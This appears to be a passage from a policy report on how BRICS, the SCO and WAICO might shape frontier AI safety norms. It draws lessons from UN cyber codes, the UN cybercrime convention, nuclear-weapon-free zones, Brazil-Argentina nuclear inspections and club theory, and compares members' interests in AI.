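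The UN adopted neither code. Just Security's *International Cyber Governance* reports that the United States and others rejected the first. A UN group of government experts only "noted" the second in its 2015 report, available on the Cyber Policy Portal. BRICS leaders used the same word in New Delhi for a Chinese proposal they had not approved.

The sponsors had made the second code easier to accept. In 2011, they wrote that people's rights online depended on national law, which critics could easily attack because several sponsors censor the internet. In 2015, they referred to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. But McKune points out that they mostly quoted the part that lets governments limit free expression, and did not mention privacy.

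Russia's persistence contributed to voluntary norms, though these were closer to what Western governments wanted. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, explain that Russia had proposed the expert groups as a step towards a treaty. The first group ended in deadlock, and the United States then steered the second away from a treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms and confidence-building measures. By 2015, the groups had also agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace.

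Russia got further with cybercrime, which it pursued separately. It had helped to draft the Budapest Convention, a European cybercrime treaty of 2001, but refused to sign because it objected to a provision on access to data across borders. Under a 2013 policy, Russian officials were to seek support for a UN alternative from the members of the SCO, BRICS and two groups of post-Soviet states, according to Just Security.

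The Cipher Brief reports that in December 2019 Russia and seventeen co-sponsors, including China, Iran and Belarus, persuaded the UN General Assembly to set up a committee to negotiate a treaty that the United States and most of Europe opposed. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, so the support of 41 per cent of the UN's members was enough to start work. A grouping that works by consensus could not have started negotiations over so many objections, but its members could vote together in the General Assembly, where a majority was enough.

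### A treaty that Russia did not write

Once negotiations began, Russia lost control of the text. It had wanted to criminalise "extremism" and incitement to subversion online. The other governments rejected most of its proposals and copied the main provisions on offences, police powers and cooperation from the Budapest Convention. They added human rights safeguards, which Iran tried to remove with Russia's support. Interest in the Budapest Convention rose during the talks, and Pavlova and colleagues count 83 countries that have signed up to it.

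The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Countries that join will help each other collect electronic evidence and recover the proceeds of crime. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories but only three of the forty ratifications the treaty needs to take effect.

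Nine of the SCO's ten members, all except Pakistan, had signed the UN cybercrime convention by the end of September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. None had ratified it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia, which had asked for the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations because it disagrees with parts of the text.

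The United States has not signed the treaty. Pavlova and colleagues say that most of the electronic evidence police need is under the jurisdiction of the United States and a few of its allies. If the United States stays out, the treaty can't give an investigator in Hanoi access to American data. A UN treaty on frontier AI would be similarly limited without the United States, because most of the leading developers are American.

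Governments could soon bring AI into the cybercrime treaty itself. They meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would cover further crimes. Russia and Egypt have already submitted proposals, and Pavlova and colleagues think Russia and others are very likely to include provisions on AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments still disagree about how much civil society may participate in the body that will oversee the treaty. A protocol could make it a crime to use an AI agent to break into a hospital. That would help prosecutors, but it would not require the agent's developer to test it before release.

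### Did the cyber norms restrain anyone?

There is little sign that they did. In Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, lists Russian cyber activity before, during and after these negotiations, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion. Seger worked for the rival treaty, so he is not a neutral judge of Russia's. But he can point to at least six governments, including those of Germany, France and Estonia, that have officially blamed Russian state bodies for attacks.

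Most of these attacks did not break the 2009 agreement, because its members promised only not to attack each other. It did not protect Ukraine or the United States. The members may have kept their promise, but the agreement has no procedure for checking.

The codes covered conduct towards all states but bound none of them. McKune found that China often cited the code as evidence of its good faith when others accused it of digital espionage. A government can therefore benefit from sponsoring a norm without changing what it does. China has also resisted rules that would make such accusations easier to pursue. At its demand, negotiators on a later UN report removed a paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for hackers who act for them from their territory.

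More broadly, McKune argues that the codes helped their sponsors justify censorship and surveillance at home. The 2009 list of threats supports her, since it includes unwelcome information alongside computer viruses. The sponsors also had a fair complaint about the power of the United States and its allies. Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 how extensively these countries monitored foreign communications, and many developing countries wanted more say over networks that American companies dominated.

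Western governments have not been eager to accept binding limits either. Pavlova and colleagues acknowledge that major powers with offensive cyber capabilities have little interest in restricting themselves. Checks would also be hard to design, because a cyber weapon is software that a government can hide, copy or deny owning.

### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Latin American governments began work on the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region after the 1962 crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967. Southeast Asian states followed with the Treaty of Bangkok in 1995, African states with the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996, and five Central Asian states with the Treaty of Semipalatinsk in 2006. The South Pacific also has one.

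The treaties' memberships overlap with groupings covered earlier. The Bangkok treaty began with the ten states that made up ASEAN until recently, the African treaty is open to the African Union's members, and four of the five states in the Central Asian treaty belong to the SCO.

Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone promise not to make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons, but they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, runs the safeguards, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear-weapons-free zones*. Each member keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with what they find. The African treaty also bans research on nuclear weapons and requires members to dismantle any existing programme, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comparative Chart NWFZ*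 (2015). The treaties have no end date, but each allows members to withdraw.

Most members of nuclear-weapon-free zones gave up very little by joining. Two had once held nuclear weapons, but both disarmed before their zones existed. South Africa built six bombs and had dismantled them by 1991. Kazakhstan inherited more than a thousand Soviet warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1995. No member has acquired a nuclear weapon since joining, but the argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about easy promises applies here, because countries such as Lesotho and Laos would probably not have acquired one even without a treaty.

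The zones can still affect countries that might change their minds. A government that suspects its neighbour of building a bomb has a reason to start its own programme, and regular inspections make that suspicion less likely. The treaties also forbid hosting an ally's nuclear missiles, which a country could do, as Cuba did, without the skill to build a bomb.

### What the nuclear powers promised

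Each zone treaty has a protocol for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five states that the main global treaty on nuclear weapons recognises as nuclear powers. Those that ratify the protocol promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. These promises are legally binding, according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*.

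| Zone | Treaty | Nuclear powers that have ratified the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Tlatelolco, 1967 | All five |
| Southeast Asia | Bangkok, 1995 | None |
| Africa | Pelindaba, 1996 | All except the United States |
| Central Asia | Semipalatinsk, 2006 | All except the United States |

The table shows the position in summer 2024 and mostly follows the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Further NWFZ Proposals and Negative Security Assurances*. The Consortium also lists the United States as having ratified the Central Asian protocol, apparently by mistake. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists it as unratified and says American ratification often stalls in the Senate, where some members worry that the protocols could conflict with promises to allies.

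Latin America got its full set of ratifications within twelve years. Southeast Asia has waited much longer, largely because its zone includes the sea up to 200 nautical miles from members' coasts. Nuclear-armed ships and submarines travel through those waters, and the powers that own them don't want a treaty to restrict their movements.

In Central Asia, the dispute was about a clause preserving members' rights and duties under earlier treaties. The United States, Britain and France argued that Russia could use an older security treaty to station nuclear weapons there despite the zone, but Britain and France later ratified anyway.

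Even after ratification, a country inside a zone may have a legal promise with exceptions written by the nuclear powers. Article 36 (2014), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, points out that these powers have reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

ASEAN and the African Union are in a similar position on AI, because they too need promises from the states that have the technology.

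The Latin American zone also had a large gap until 1994, because the treaty did not fully apply to Argentina or Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. By then, the two countries had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In July 1991, Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It verifies that neither country diverts nuclear material to make explosives.

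The method is similar to bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If inspectors measure the stock and find only 1,020, the operator has to account for the missing 30. Measurement error or material stuck in pipes may explain some of the gap, but a larger gap is harder to explain this way.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an organisation that Brazil and Argentina run as equals. Each country appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and six of the twelve officials in its secretariat. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap roles every year. Another eleven people provide administrative support.

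Each government nominates inspectors who work in its own nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. In 2024, it had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors available and used 55 of them. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and vice versa, so the people checking each plant understand the technology and have a national interest in noticing anything wrong.

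| ABACC in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to verify a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Days of work by inspectors | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil took up more of the inspectors' time partly because one of its power stations was moving used fuel into dry storage, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously between April and September.

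During the year, inspectors took 1,581 measurements with portable equipment and collected 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratories to analyse. They also collected 56 environmental samples, which can contain particles of undeclared uranium. Between visits, ABACC relied on 47 of its own cameras and on 1,265 seals, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container.

This work takes surprisingly few people. At 220 working days a year, 543 days equals about two and a half full-time jobs, in addition to the 23 people in the secretariat and its support staff. The workload has also been steady, with 120 inspections in 2012, according to ABACC's *2012 Annual Report* (2016), and 119 in 2025, according to its website (ABACC).

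The secretariat found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the agreement. On its own, this would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because both governments want a good result and could in theory agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA reduces that risk by inspecting alongside ABACC and drawing its own conclusions, under an agreement with ABACC and the two countries that has been in force since March 1994. If one country seriously breaks the original agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

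### Why two rivals accepted it

Argentina and Brazil each had reason to worry about the other. Both had started nuclear programmes in the 1950s, and military governments later developed uranium enrichment largely in secret. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil announced the same in 1987. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators keep enriching the uranium, so neither country could judge the other's intentions from the equipment alone.

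Brazil and Argentina also disliked the global alternative, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which lets five powers keep their weapons while all other members renounce them. Oliveira and Do Canto, who both worked at ABACC, write in *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* (2014) that the two countries considered the treaty discriminatory and harmful to countries without nuclear weapons, and that this led them to create a common control system. Under ABACC, each country accepted the same limits as the other.

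Many BRICS governments similarly suspect that rich countries want to write AI rules that preserve their own lead. The nuclear case suggests that this suspicion need not prevent strict checks. Brazil and Argentina objected to unequal obligations, but then agreed to some of the most intrusive inspections in the world. They later joined the non-proliferation treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

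Both countries had also returned to civilian rule, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents wanted closer trade and more control over their armed forces. In 1987 and 1988, they visited each other's enrichment plants. The visits had no legal force, but by the time officials negotiated inspections, each side had already seen sites the other had once kept secret.

Argentina and Brazil gave up little compared with what they gained. Neither had a bomb to dismantle, and both kept their reactors and their enrichment plants, five of which are under ABACC's safeguards today. Each gave up the option of building a bomb, which would have been expensive and would have prompted the other to respond.

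### What would carry over to AI

ABACC's method relies on stolen uranium leaving a shortfall in a plant's accounts. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive. Chips and data centres are easier to count, so checks on AI would probably have to begin with the hardware.

Nuclear inspectors also have agreed measures of danger. The uranium in reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, while a typical bomb needs about 90 per cent. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for someone to make a first bomb. Governments have no equally reliable number for AI, since the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

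Zones are an even poorer fit, because they work by keeping weapons out of a territory. ASEAN could ban companies from selling an untested model in its markets, but people could still download an open-weight model from elsewhere. A criminal could also use a model outside the zone to attack a hospital in Manila.

A better idea is to follow the model of the protocols. ASEAN or the African Union could ask the United States and China to promise not to use AI agents against their members' hospitals or power grids. The United States has ratified only one of the five nuclear protocols, so it is unlikely to answer quickly. Such a promise would also be harder to rely on than the nuclear one. A state hit by a missile can usually tell who launched it, but an attack by an AI agent may pass through computers in several countries, and its sponsor can deny involvement.

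ABACC's equal structure would be hard to reproduce in BRICS, the SCO or WAICO. Brazil and Argentina each had nuclear facilities for the other to inspect. In these groupings, only China has a frontier developer, so Indian and Brazilian inspectors could visit a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, but Chinese inspectors would have nothing comparable to visit in India or Brazil. The United States and China are the closest match to Brazil and Argentina. Both belong to the G20, though they could agree on inspections without it.

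Countries that restrict frontier AI would have more to lose than Brazil and Argentina did when they accepted nuclear safeguards. Neither country earned money from bombs, and safeguards left their power stations running. AI developers sell the same general skills that make their models dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable both to companies that want to fix them and to criminals who want to exploit them, so strict limits on that ability would cost developers customers. Limits on help with biological weapons would cost them less business, because few customers need help with the most dangerous steps. This makes biological weapons a more promising subject for a first agreement.

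Companies would also worry that inspectors might steal their methods, but nuclear inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem. In 2004, Brazil refused to give the IAEA a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on a way for inspectors to verify the uranium without seeing the whole machines. Inspectors might similarly be able to run agreed tests on an AI model without seeing its parameters or how the company trained it.

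Some steps would not require a treaty. The presidents of Brazil and Argentina visited each other's nuclear plants three years before the two countries agreed to inspections. American and Chinese testing laboratories could begin by hosting each other's specialists. Each could also try the other's test for dangerous biological knowledge on a model both can already download.

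## What do members want, and where do they disagree?

Most members of these groupings want computing power, training, investment and a larger role in writing the rules for AI. They disagree mainly about which countries to depend on for the technology. China and other suppliers offer them considerable help, but none of the main offers requires a government to test powerful models or report incidents.

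### Why states pay to join a club

The American economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). It covers goods shared by a limited group of people, which lie between private goods, such as a loaf of bread, and public goods, such as national defence. One of his examples is a swimming pool, which rich people buy for themselves and people with less money share. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded, and the club can lock out anyone who does not pay.

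A shared data centre works much like the pool, but safety is closer to national defence. If a developer makes sure its model cannot help terrorists, people everywhere benefit, including in countries that paid nothing for the tests. Each government is therefore tempted to let others pay, which economists call *free-riding*.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how strong this temptation is for climate change. In his simplest model, a country acting alone considers only its own share of the damage its emissions cause. With ten equal countries, each would tax carbon at a tenth of the rate best for all of them. Ordinary agreements help little, because the more countries join, the more each can gain by leaving and relying on the rest. The only stable groups have two or three members. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, so the carbon price would rise to only a fifth of the best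 level.

Nordhaus proposed that a club of countries adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would persuade most countries to join if the carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton. He writes that clubs in general succeed if members share something valuable, each gains more than it gives up, they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

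*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal for AI, in which an international organisation would certify which states meet safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

BRICS would find such penalties hard to accept. At their May 2026 meeting, its foreign ministers condemned unilateral economic sanctions and defended non-discriminatory trade, according to the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*. A club that rewarded members would fit these principles better than one that taxed outsiders, since a government can withhold a benefit without imposing a sanction.

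### When a state joins, refuses or cheats

Suppose a club gives its members computing power and requires them to have powerful models tested before release. The figures below are invented and apply to one medium-sized state for one year.

- The tests cost the state $50 million.
- They prevent $500 million of harm worldwide. This state would have suffered 2 per cent of it, so it saves $10 million.
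- Following the rule therefore costs the state $40 million overall.
- Each member pays a deposit of $60 million. If inspectors catch a member cheating, it loses the deposit and the year's computing power.

Without a club, the state would not run the tests, because it would spend $50 million to save itself $10 million. The world as a whole would gain $500 million if the tests were run.

With a club, the result depends on how much the computing power is worth to the state (*B*, in millions of dollars) and on the chance that inspectors catch a cheat (*p*):

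join and comply = B − 40

join and cheat = (1 − p) × B − p × 60

stay out = 0

| Value of the computing power | Chance of getting caught | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | +60 | +20 | Join and comply |
| $100 million | 10% | +60 | +84 | Join and cheat |
| $30 million | 50% | −10 | −15 | Stay out |
| $30 million | 10% | −10 | +21 | Join and cheat |

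When the computing power is worth $100 million, members do better by being honest than by cheating if the chance of getting caught exceeds 25 per cent. The benefit must be large enough to attract members, and inspection must be strict enough to make them follow the rule.

Competition between suppliers makes it harder for them to demand safety commitments. If joining the club and complying would leave the same state with $60 million, it does better to accept a rival's offer of $80 million worth of computing power with no safety duties. The United States and China are both looking for AI partners, and each has reason to fear that a strict condition would send a government to the other.

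The calculation is also very different for a country with frontier developers. China would probably supply much of the club's computing power, so it would gain little from access, while delays to Moonshot or Alibaba could cost far more than $50 million. The club could persuade Brazil or Indonesia to follow a testing rule, but the rule would matter most in China, which would need some other reward, such as customers or diplomatic support.

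### What members can get

Developing countries have good reason to want help. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (China News Service, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 87 per cent of the world's AI models and 91 per cent of venture capital. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of data-centre capacity.

| Benefit | Main source | Size | Condition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
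| Training | China | 5,000 places over five years | None announced |
| AI application centres | China | Six, each for a different grouping | None announced |
| Weather warnings | China | 30 countries | None announced |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese companies | Free to anyone | None on governments |
| Development loans | New Development Bank | No sum set aside for AI | None specific to AI |
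| Data centres and chips | American companies, in the Gulf | $1.5 billion in one Emirati deal | Rules on security and suppliers |
| A louder voice at the UN | BRICS and WAICO | 11 and 38 votes out of 193 | None |

**Training and centres.** Xi Jinping announced the first three offers in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). The training offer, which includes seminars, provides 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the world's roughly 130 developing countries. The courses may be short, like the six-day workshop that China held at Peking University in September for participants from 37 countries, which Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) describes.

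The six centres are for BRICS, the SCO, ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. China already runs a BRICS centre and presented plans for an SCO one in 2025.

Open-weight models may be worth more to members than all the courses, but China cannot use them as a reward because outsiders can download them too. Running them also requires expensive hardware. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need at least twenty to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Computing power and technical help are easier to reserve for members.

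**Loans and investment.** The New Development Bank, which the original five BRICS members founded with $50 billion in subscribed capital, could pay for data centres or the power stations they need. Jiang recommends using the bank to fund electricity and networks but suggests no amount. The bank could require borrowers to report serious AI incidents at any data centre it financed, much as development banks set environmental conditions for dams and roads. Companies also invest directly, as when the Chinese firm Longsys spent 859 million yuan expanding a plant in São Paulo that packages and tests memory chips.

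**Members want a voice at the UN.** Many governments have had little part in international work on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count in which 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven major AI initiatives, and seven states had joined them all. BRICS members can support each other's proposals, but their eleven votes are only 6 per cent of the General Assembly. Brazil and India also want more influence in the Security Council. China and Russia said again in May that they support a greater role for both, without promising either country a permanent seat.

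### Who sets conditions

China presents the absence of conditions as a sign of respect. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, invited more states to join WAICO and said every country has the right to a development path that suits its own circumstances. This may appeal to a government that has long objected to Western conditions on aid. Attaching no conditions also leaves China with less influence over what recipients do with the technology.

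Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international texts and bodies on AI. They used WAICO's proposed design because governments had not yet signed the agreement. They found that Western-led bodies such as the G7's Hiroshima process tend to choose members that share certain values, while WAICO would be open by design, requiring only that members be sovereign states.

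They also scored what each text emphasises:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each subject counts for 0, ½ or 1. WAICO and the BRICS leaders' Rio statement both score +2, the highest result. The Bletchley Declaration scores −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The scores fit what the groupings emphasise, but the formula treats safety as the opposite of development. A text could score +2 with nothing on safety, or by scoring 1 on safety and on each of the three subjects on the other side, so the scores are not evidence that safety and development conflict in practice.

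The clearest example of conditional access comes from the United States. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company, and give it access to Microsoft's cloud computing. Jiang reports that the Biden administration required G42 to get rid of equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, explained the policy by saying "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp".

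G42 accepted because it could not easily get equally good technology elsewhere, as the worked example would predict. But the condition concerned the origin of its equipment. The United States could in principle have used the same bargaining power to ask for independent tests of G42's models, and China could ask for such tests when it finances a data centre abroad.

### How far apart the members are

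In July 2026, Jiang and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the fullest comparison of BRICS members on AI. They found large differences in capability, law and dependence on Western technology.

BRICS members want different things because they differ widely in access to basic infrastructure and in AI development. In Ethiopia, about 55 per cent of people had electricity in 2022 and a quarter use the internet, while almost everyone in the United Arab Emirates is online. China applied for 61 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2022, compared with 21 per cent for the United States and small shares for the other BRICS members. Patents are a rough measure, because many are never useful, but the gap is large. A shared laboratory for testing models would be useful to the Emirates now, while Ethiopia may benefit more from wider access to electricity.

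Jiang describes three legal approaches: binding rules with flexible guidance, laws that follow pilot projects, and industry standards with public participation. Brazil has a data protection authority that can require companies to report major failures of their algorithms. India prefers to start with guidelines and let companies try new technology under supervision. South Africa combines a strict law on personal data with voluntary standards.

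Most of the laws in the comparison protect personal data or deal with faked images and voices. Members would have trouble combining their data laws, since each member's companies and officials are used to their own. A rule on testing whether models can help with biological weapons would be new to most members. Few would have to repeal anything to adopt it, so it could be easier to agree on than a common data law.

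Jiang divides eight of the eleven members into three groups by their dependence on Western technology. The last column is an inference from the rest of his account.

| Members | Relationship with Western technology | Likely view of shared BRICS computing power |
|---|---|---|
| India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Depend on it heavily and try to limit the risk | Useful as a reserve, if it does not upset American suppliers |
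| Brazil, South Africa, Egypt | Look for several suppliers | Welcome as an extra choice |
| Russia, Iran | Sanctions cut them off, so they build their own | Very valuable |

China, Indonesia and Ethiopia are in none of the groups. China's absence matters because other members can come to depend on China too. Egypt, for example, is investing in AI parks with Chinese companies. Jiang treats this as a way to escape Western export controls, but an Egyptian official might reasonably worry about replacing one foreign supplier with another.

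The comparison reflects a Chinese point of view in other ways too. Jiang describes Western export controls as "suppression" and often recommends Chinese infrastructure, training and standards as the remedy. But he includes points that are awkward for Beijing, such as India's wariness of dominant powers in both East and West, and an estimate that China will be short of 4 million AI specialists in 2030. The electricity and patent figures come from the World Bank and Stanford University, so they do not depend on his politics.

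He also writes that members have no shared understanding of the risks that AI systems may pose. He recommends joint research on the loss of control, common guidelines for assessing and certifying AI security, and a platform for responding to emergencies. These proposals go further than anything BRICS leaders have adopted, and they come from a university with close links to China's work on AI diplomacy.

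### Four disagreements

**India and China** both want to speak for developing countries on AI. India has its own summit, and China has the Shanghai conference and WAICO. India also needs Chinese help less than most members do. Its government reported 38,000 advanced chips in February 2026 and planned to add 20,000, though Jiang elsewhere puts the publicly funded pool at about 18,000. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are building data centres in India, partly in return for access to its market.

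India can also bargain with American developers directly. At its February summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic joined Indian companies in signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in neglected languages, including India's 22 official ones. BRICS would have to offer India something it cannot get by dealing with the companies directly.

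The rivalry between India and China need not prevent agreement on a hazard, because India accepted the wording on biological weapons agreed in Seoul in 2024. It would be a bigger obstacle to agreeing on who runs the tests. India could more easily accept a rule that let each member choose a qualified laboratory than one that sent every model to Shanghai.

**The Gulf states** have money and energy but need American chips. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates accepted strict security standards and trade checks in their agreements with Washington. Jiang says their investment funds negotiate clauses to protect themselves if American policy changes. Saudi Arabia's place in BRICS is unclear. Jiang counts it as a full member, but *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) refers to eleven members and names only ten, leaving out Saudi Arabia.

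**Russia and Iran** want access to advanced chips, which the Gulf states would find hardest to share. Russia has had very little access to the best chips from Nvidia and AMD since 2022 and is spending billions of roubles on its own chips. Jiang says that Russia sees BRICS as a way around Western restrictions, and that Iranian companies develop models with Russian researchers. If the Emirates let Russia use a data centre full of American chips, they could lose their own supply. A shared BRICS computer would therefore have to run on Chinese chips, exclude some members or stay small.

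American policy has treated BRICS members differently from one another. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule on chip exports put China, Russia and Iran in the strictest of three groups and almost all the other members in the middle one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but members in the middle group had already seen that they could lose access to chips by moving closer to those three.

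**Brazil** has shown more interest than most members in regulating AI at home. Its data law has been in force since 2020, and its Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. It also has experience of adjusting to standards that others wrote, because it has to keep its data rules compatible with the EU's. Brazil would be a natural sponsor for a duty to report AI incidents, but the leaders' statement from the Rio summit, which it chaired, contained no such duty. Its government either did not ask for one or could not persuade the others.

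### How a war stopped a text

The war involving Iran kept BRICS foreign ministers from agreeing on a joint statement in May 2026. Iran and the United Arab Emirates took sharply opposed positions, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS reaches consensus on New Delhi declaration after West Asia differences* (2026).

AI does not seem to have been in dispute, but the ministers were negotiating a single document, so the paragraph on AI lost its status as a joint text along with the rest of the document. A member that had spent months winning support for a sentence on biological weapons could have lost agreement on that sentence in the same way.

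BRICS leaders agreed the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September, after the war had delayed a joint text by four months. Iran and the United Arab Emirates settled their differences over the text after private talks, according to *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (The Hitavada, 2026). Negotiators worked until four in the morning, according to *BRICS reaches consensus on joint statement after marathon negotiations* (Jacob, 2026). *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026) called the result a significant diplomatic breakthrough.

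BRICS leaders agreed on the Delhi declaration by stating principles and leaving out names. They opposed unprovoked aggression, supported sovereignty and international law, and expressed concern about attacks on civilian infrastructure and peaceful nuclear plants. Hindustan Times' *How India pulled off BRICS consensus on Delhi declaration* (2026) reports that they also endorsed India's view that "dialogue and diplomacy" are the only way to settle conflicts.

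That method suits a war between members, because the leaders' first aim was to avoid an open split. It works badly for a safety rule, because a rule that leaves out the hazard, the threshold and who must act requires nothing of developers. India's success in September shows that a skilled chair can rescue a declaration, but the same skill could easily produce just another general statement in favour of trustworthy AI.

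A separate document on AI would be less exposed to quarrels over a war. BRICS leaders adopted one at Rio. Members would still need consensus, but Iran and the Emirates could approve a text on testing models without settling who was to blame for an attack.

### What China could change in 2027

Zhang reports that BRICS leaders have promised full support for China's year as chair. Besides drafting the leaders' text, China could call meetings that the group has never held, such as a regular meeting of the officials who test AI models. This would be a small addition, since India organised more than 400 meetings during its year.

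China could offer to go first by describing in a draft how its own developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The other members would then have a real practice to discuss, and most could endorse it without taking on any burden. China is unusually free to propose such a rule because it would apply mainly to its own companies.

It could also change its own offers without anyone else's agreement. If it reserved a tenth of its 5,000 training places for people who test models, it would train 500 of them in five years, about four for each developing country. It could give priority for a new data centre to governments that name a contact point for AI incidents. Governments could meet either condition easily, so few would turn to another supplier to avoid it.

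It is uncertain whether China wants to do this. In his July speech calling for human control of AI, Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). He was probably complaining about American chip controls, but another government could use the same argument against a rule that delayed a model's release on security grounds.

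The chair cannot remove anyone's veto. India could refuse to endorse WAICO or a Chinese laboratory, and the Gulf states could refuse any plan that endangered their chip supply. China cannot end the sanctions on Russia and Iran or give BRICS authority over American developers. A new dispute between members could also hold up the leaders' declaration again, regardless of its AI provisions.

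## How could a norm reach the companies that build frontier AI?

The most direct route is Chinese law, because China is the only member of BRICS, the SCO or WAICO with authority over a frontier developer. Other members can attach conditions to the AI they buy and the data centres they host, propose a text at the UN, or join an understanding that the United States and China have already reached. American developers are hard to reach by any of these routes without the US government's consent. But the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule on publishing weights could matter even if the United States did not join.

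### Where the models and the computing power are

On 3 December 2026, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

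These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The United States also has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give these estimates for the end of 2026:

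| Region | Capacity in gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | Over 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 | 14% |
| Europe, the Middle East and Africa | About 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | About 2 | 2% |

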